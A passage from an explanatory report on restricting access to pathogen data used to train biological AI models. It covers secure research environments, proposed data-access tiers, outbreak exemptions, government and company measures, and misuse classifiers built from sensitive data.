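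Such a ban already exists in a related field. All of Us, an NIH programme that holds health and genetic data from volunteers, lets researchers build models inside its online workbench but not take them out. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, says this restriction means the programme may not be a suitable example for biological training data in general. But the report says All of Us does show how an operator can contain the whole process, from the data to the finished tool and its users.

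All of Us also vets researchers more than their purposes. Researchers qualify through their institution, a training course and an exam. They then post a public description of each study, but don't need a committee to approve each new request. This is faster than NIH's usual procedure, but it would be a weak check for BDL-4 data because a qualified researcher can still choose a dangerous project.

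Nobody has shown that these environments can handle large training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues cite successful examples from health research, such as OpenSAFELY in England, but acknowledge that they lie "outside the domain of large-scale AI training runs". Large runs might need dedicated computing clusters or a partnership with a big cloud company. Training the largest version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion weights, on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA took far more computing power than most research environments were built to provide. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. They are also cautious about secure enclaves, and say that keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project may be very difficult or impossible.

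The secure environment may not need to support full-scale training. If researchers can restore a filtered model's viral abilities with $80 of computing, approved researchers can do the same inside the environment. They could pretrain a model elsewhere on unrestricted data, bring in the weights and do only the last, much smaller stage on the restricted data. The virology institute's vaccine model would fit this pattern. The finished model would have to stay inside, so its developer could offer it as a service to approved laboratories but not as an ordinary commercial product.

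### Can anyone pick out the risky data?

The National Academies argue that nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove so that a model can't make risky predictions but can still make related useful ones. For example, data that help a model predict greater virulence may also help it confirm that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The main alternative is to exclude large swaths of data, but they warn that this is impractical and would probably hinder research, since a model's abilities depend on its data.

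Maiwald and colleagues found that removing every viral protein from the training data did almost no damage to predictions about other proteins, so a broad exclusion need not ruin a model for the rest of biology. But the vaccine example involves work on viruses, which the exclusion harms as much as it hinders misuse. Black and colleagues, who favour safeguards, also warn that weakening a model's abilities with viruses could slow vaccine design in a pandemic.

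This is a good argument against deleting the data but a weaker one against controlling access to it, because approved vaccine researchers could still train on everything. Deciding which data to restrict is still difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses that need testing, and they want clear rules that name viral families, types of data and quantities. If the rules are too broad, researchers on many harmless projects will have to wait for permission.

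### A new outbreak

Restrictions could do the most damage at the start of a pandemic, when scientists everywhere need data at once. The proposal therefore exempts data on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. A University of Virginia scientist who otherwise admires the proposal asks in a blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), whether the exemption would have come in time.

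Researchers shared the first genome of the Covid-19 virus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such results to choose vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not declare a pandemic until March. An expert panel would have had to lift the access restrictions while nobody knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before the panel had met.

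The delay would have varied with the type of data. A bare genome sequence would probably have fallen under BDL-1, where a scientist needs little more than an account. The studies of how the virus binds to cells could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, where access would have needed approval.

An exemption for the pathogen causing an outbreak would also not automatically cover data on its relatives, which vaccine designers may need. As Pannu herself points out, they knew in early 2020 which protein to target because of years of research on an earlier coronavirus. Governments could reduce both problems by accrediting vaccine laboratories in advance, so that they already have access when an outbreak begins, and by lifting restrictions automatically after an agreed trigger. However, any data they release in an emergency will stay public afterwards, even if the alarm proves false.

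### Public data and unrestricted sequences

Much pathogen data is already on the internet and can't be withdrawn. Black and colleagues used only public sequences. Because existing data can't be withdrawn, Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting only new data. Their proposal can't remove the abilities that models can gain from today's public data, but it might keep future models from gaining more. How much it would prevent depends on whether the most dangerous data has yet to be produced and whether other countries adopt similar rules, since a dataset published in one country is available in all of them.

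A deeper objection is that models may be able to work out how a virus behaves from its genetic sequence alone. The levels assume they can't, which is why the strictest controls apply to functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already use only sequences to predict how well viruses thrive, and say the levels would need revision if models can generalise widely from sequence data.

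Some of the evidence supports the objection. The specialised tool that did best in Black and colleagues' test uses predicted structural and physical information as well as sequences. In the protein study, further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap on viral mutations. The remaining gap was larger when the unfiltered model received the same training.

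However, excluding one viral family's sequences hurt predictions for that family but mostly not for others, so the models did not fully make up for the missing data with what they had learned about biology in general. This supports controls on new sequences from dangerous families. It provides little evidence for or against controls at the higher levels, because none of these experiments measured how much functional data on viruses add to a model already trained on the sequences. Comparing models trained with and without functional data would test the central assumption directly, and would be a good use for a trusted research environment.

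### What governments have done

The levels appear to remain a proposal. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), a Harvard report published in August, found that the United States had no federal framework for judging the risks of biological training data. It recommends that NIH extend its tiered access for human genetic data to more kinds of biological data, and that Congress create a central office to set common standards. In June, members of both houses introduced legislation to designate biological data a strategic national resource, which could justify wider use as easily as tighter control.

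One existing US rule does limit such data indirectly. In January 2025 the government put export controls on certain advanced laboratory instruments, partly to keep rival countries from using them to generate such data.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. As Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe it, the draft would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers, and would create an advisory group to monitor biological AI models and issue alerts. Neither measure restricts who may train on pathogen data. In the UK, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new body in October, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. The announcement mentions no controls on pathogen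 data.

Companies have gone further in controlling access to models than governments have in controlling access to data. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, to vetted users such as biodefence organisations and allied governments. Because the model stays on OpenAI's servers, the company can enforce that limit, but it can also change it. Google DeepMind first offered its protein model AlphaFold 3 only through a website. After researchers complained, it made the weights available on request for non-commercial research, a limit that depends much more on users keeping their word. Most developers do less. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a review of about 370 biological models in which fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications described any safeguard.

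### Secret knowledge for misuse detectors

Sensitive data can also help developers recognise dangerous requests. To block questions about weapons, a developer needs to know which questions are worrying, and the people best able to judge often work for governments. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

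In the nuclear field, much of the enforcement is legal. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues explain that US law classifies certain nuclear information as soon as it is created. An agency that holds such information can give a developer unclassified warning signs, or test the developer's classifier on secret examples and return only the scores. The developer never receives the secrets, so it cannot reuse them. The agency relies on the developer's promise to limit how it uses any material the agency does hand over, unless the parties add technical controls such as an enclave.

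Biological information has no such automatic classification, so a detector built from the virology corpus would need the other safeguards. It would be easier to confine than a chatbot, because it only has to return a verdict, such as "refer this order to a human", and a program can check that nothing longer leaves the machine. Companies that make DNA to order already refer suspicious requests for human review. The institute could let a developer train and run the detector inside a research environment, keeping both the corpus and the weights there. The operator would still have to limit who can query the detector, because a long series of verdicts could reveal which orders it would flag.

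### User conversations kept for safety training

AI companies also store conversations in which users seem to be attempting something dangerous. A company might promise to use these only for safety training, for example to teach a classifier to recognise similar attempts. The company is both data holder and developer, so no outside institute can withhold a key. Users cannot see which training runs used their conversations.

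The limit then depends on data protection law, the company's promise to its users and its internal controls. Labels like those in Meta's Policy Zones could block an ordinary training job from opening the safety-only conversations, and an auditor could inspect the labels and the logs. This would prevent most accidental misuse, but it would not stop the company from deliberately relabeling the data.

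"Safety training" can also mean different things. If the conversations train only a separate classifier, an auditor can check that only that file depends on them and that it does only one job. If the company uses them to teach its main model to refuse dangerous requests, the training changes the weights behind every product, and the model may also learn something about the dangerous subject. A promise to use the conversations only for classifiers would be much easier to check. Companies that want to learn from one another's cases could use federated learning, which Bloomfield and colleagues suggest for detecting suspicious access to pathogen data across institutions.
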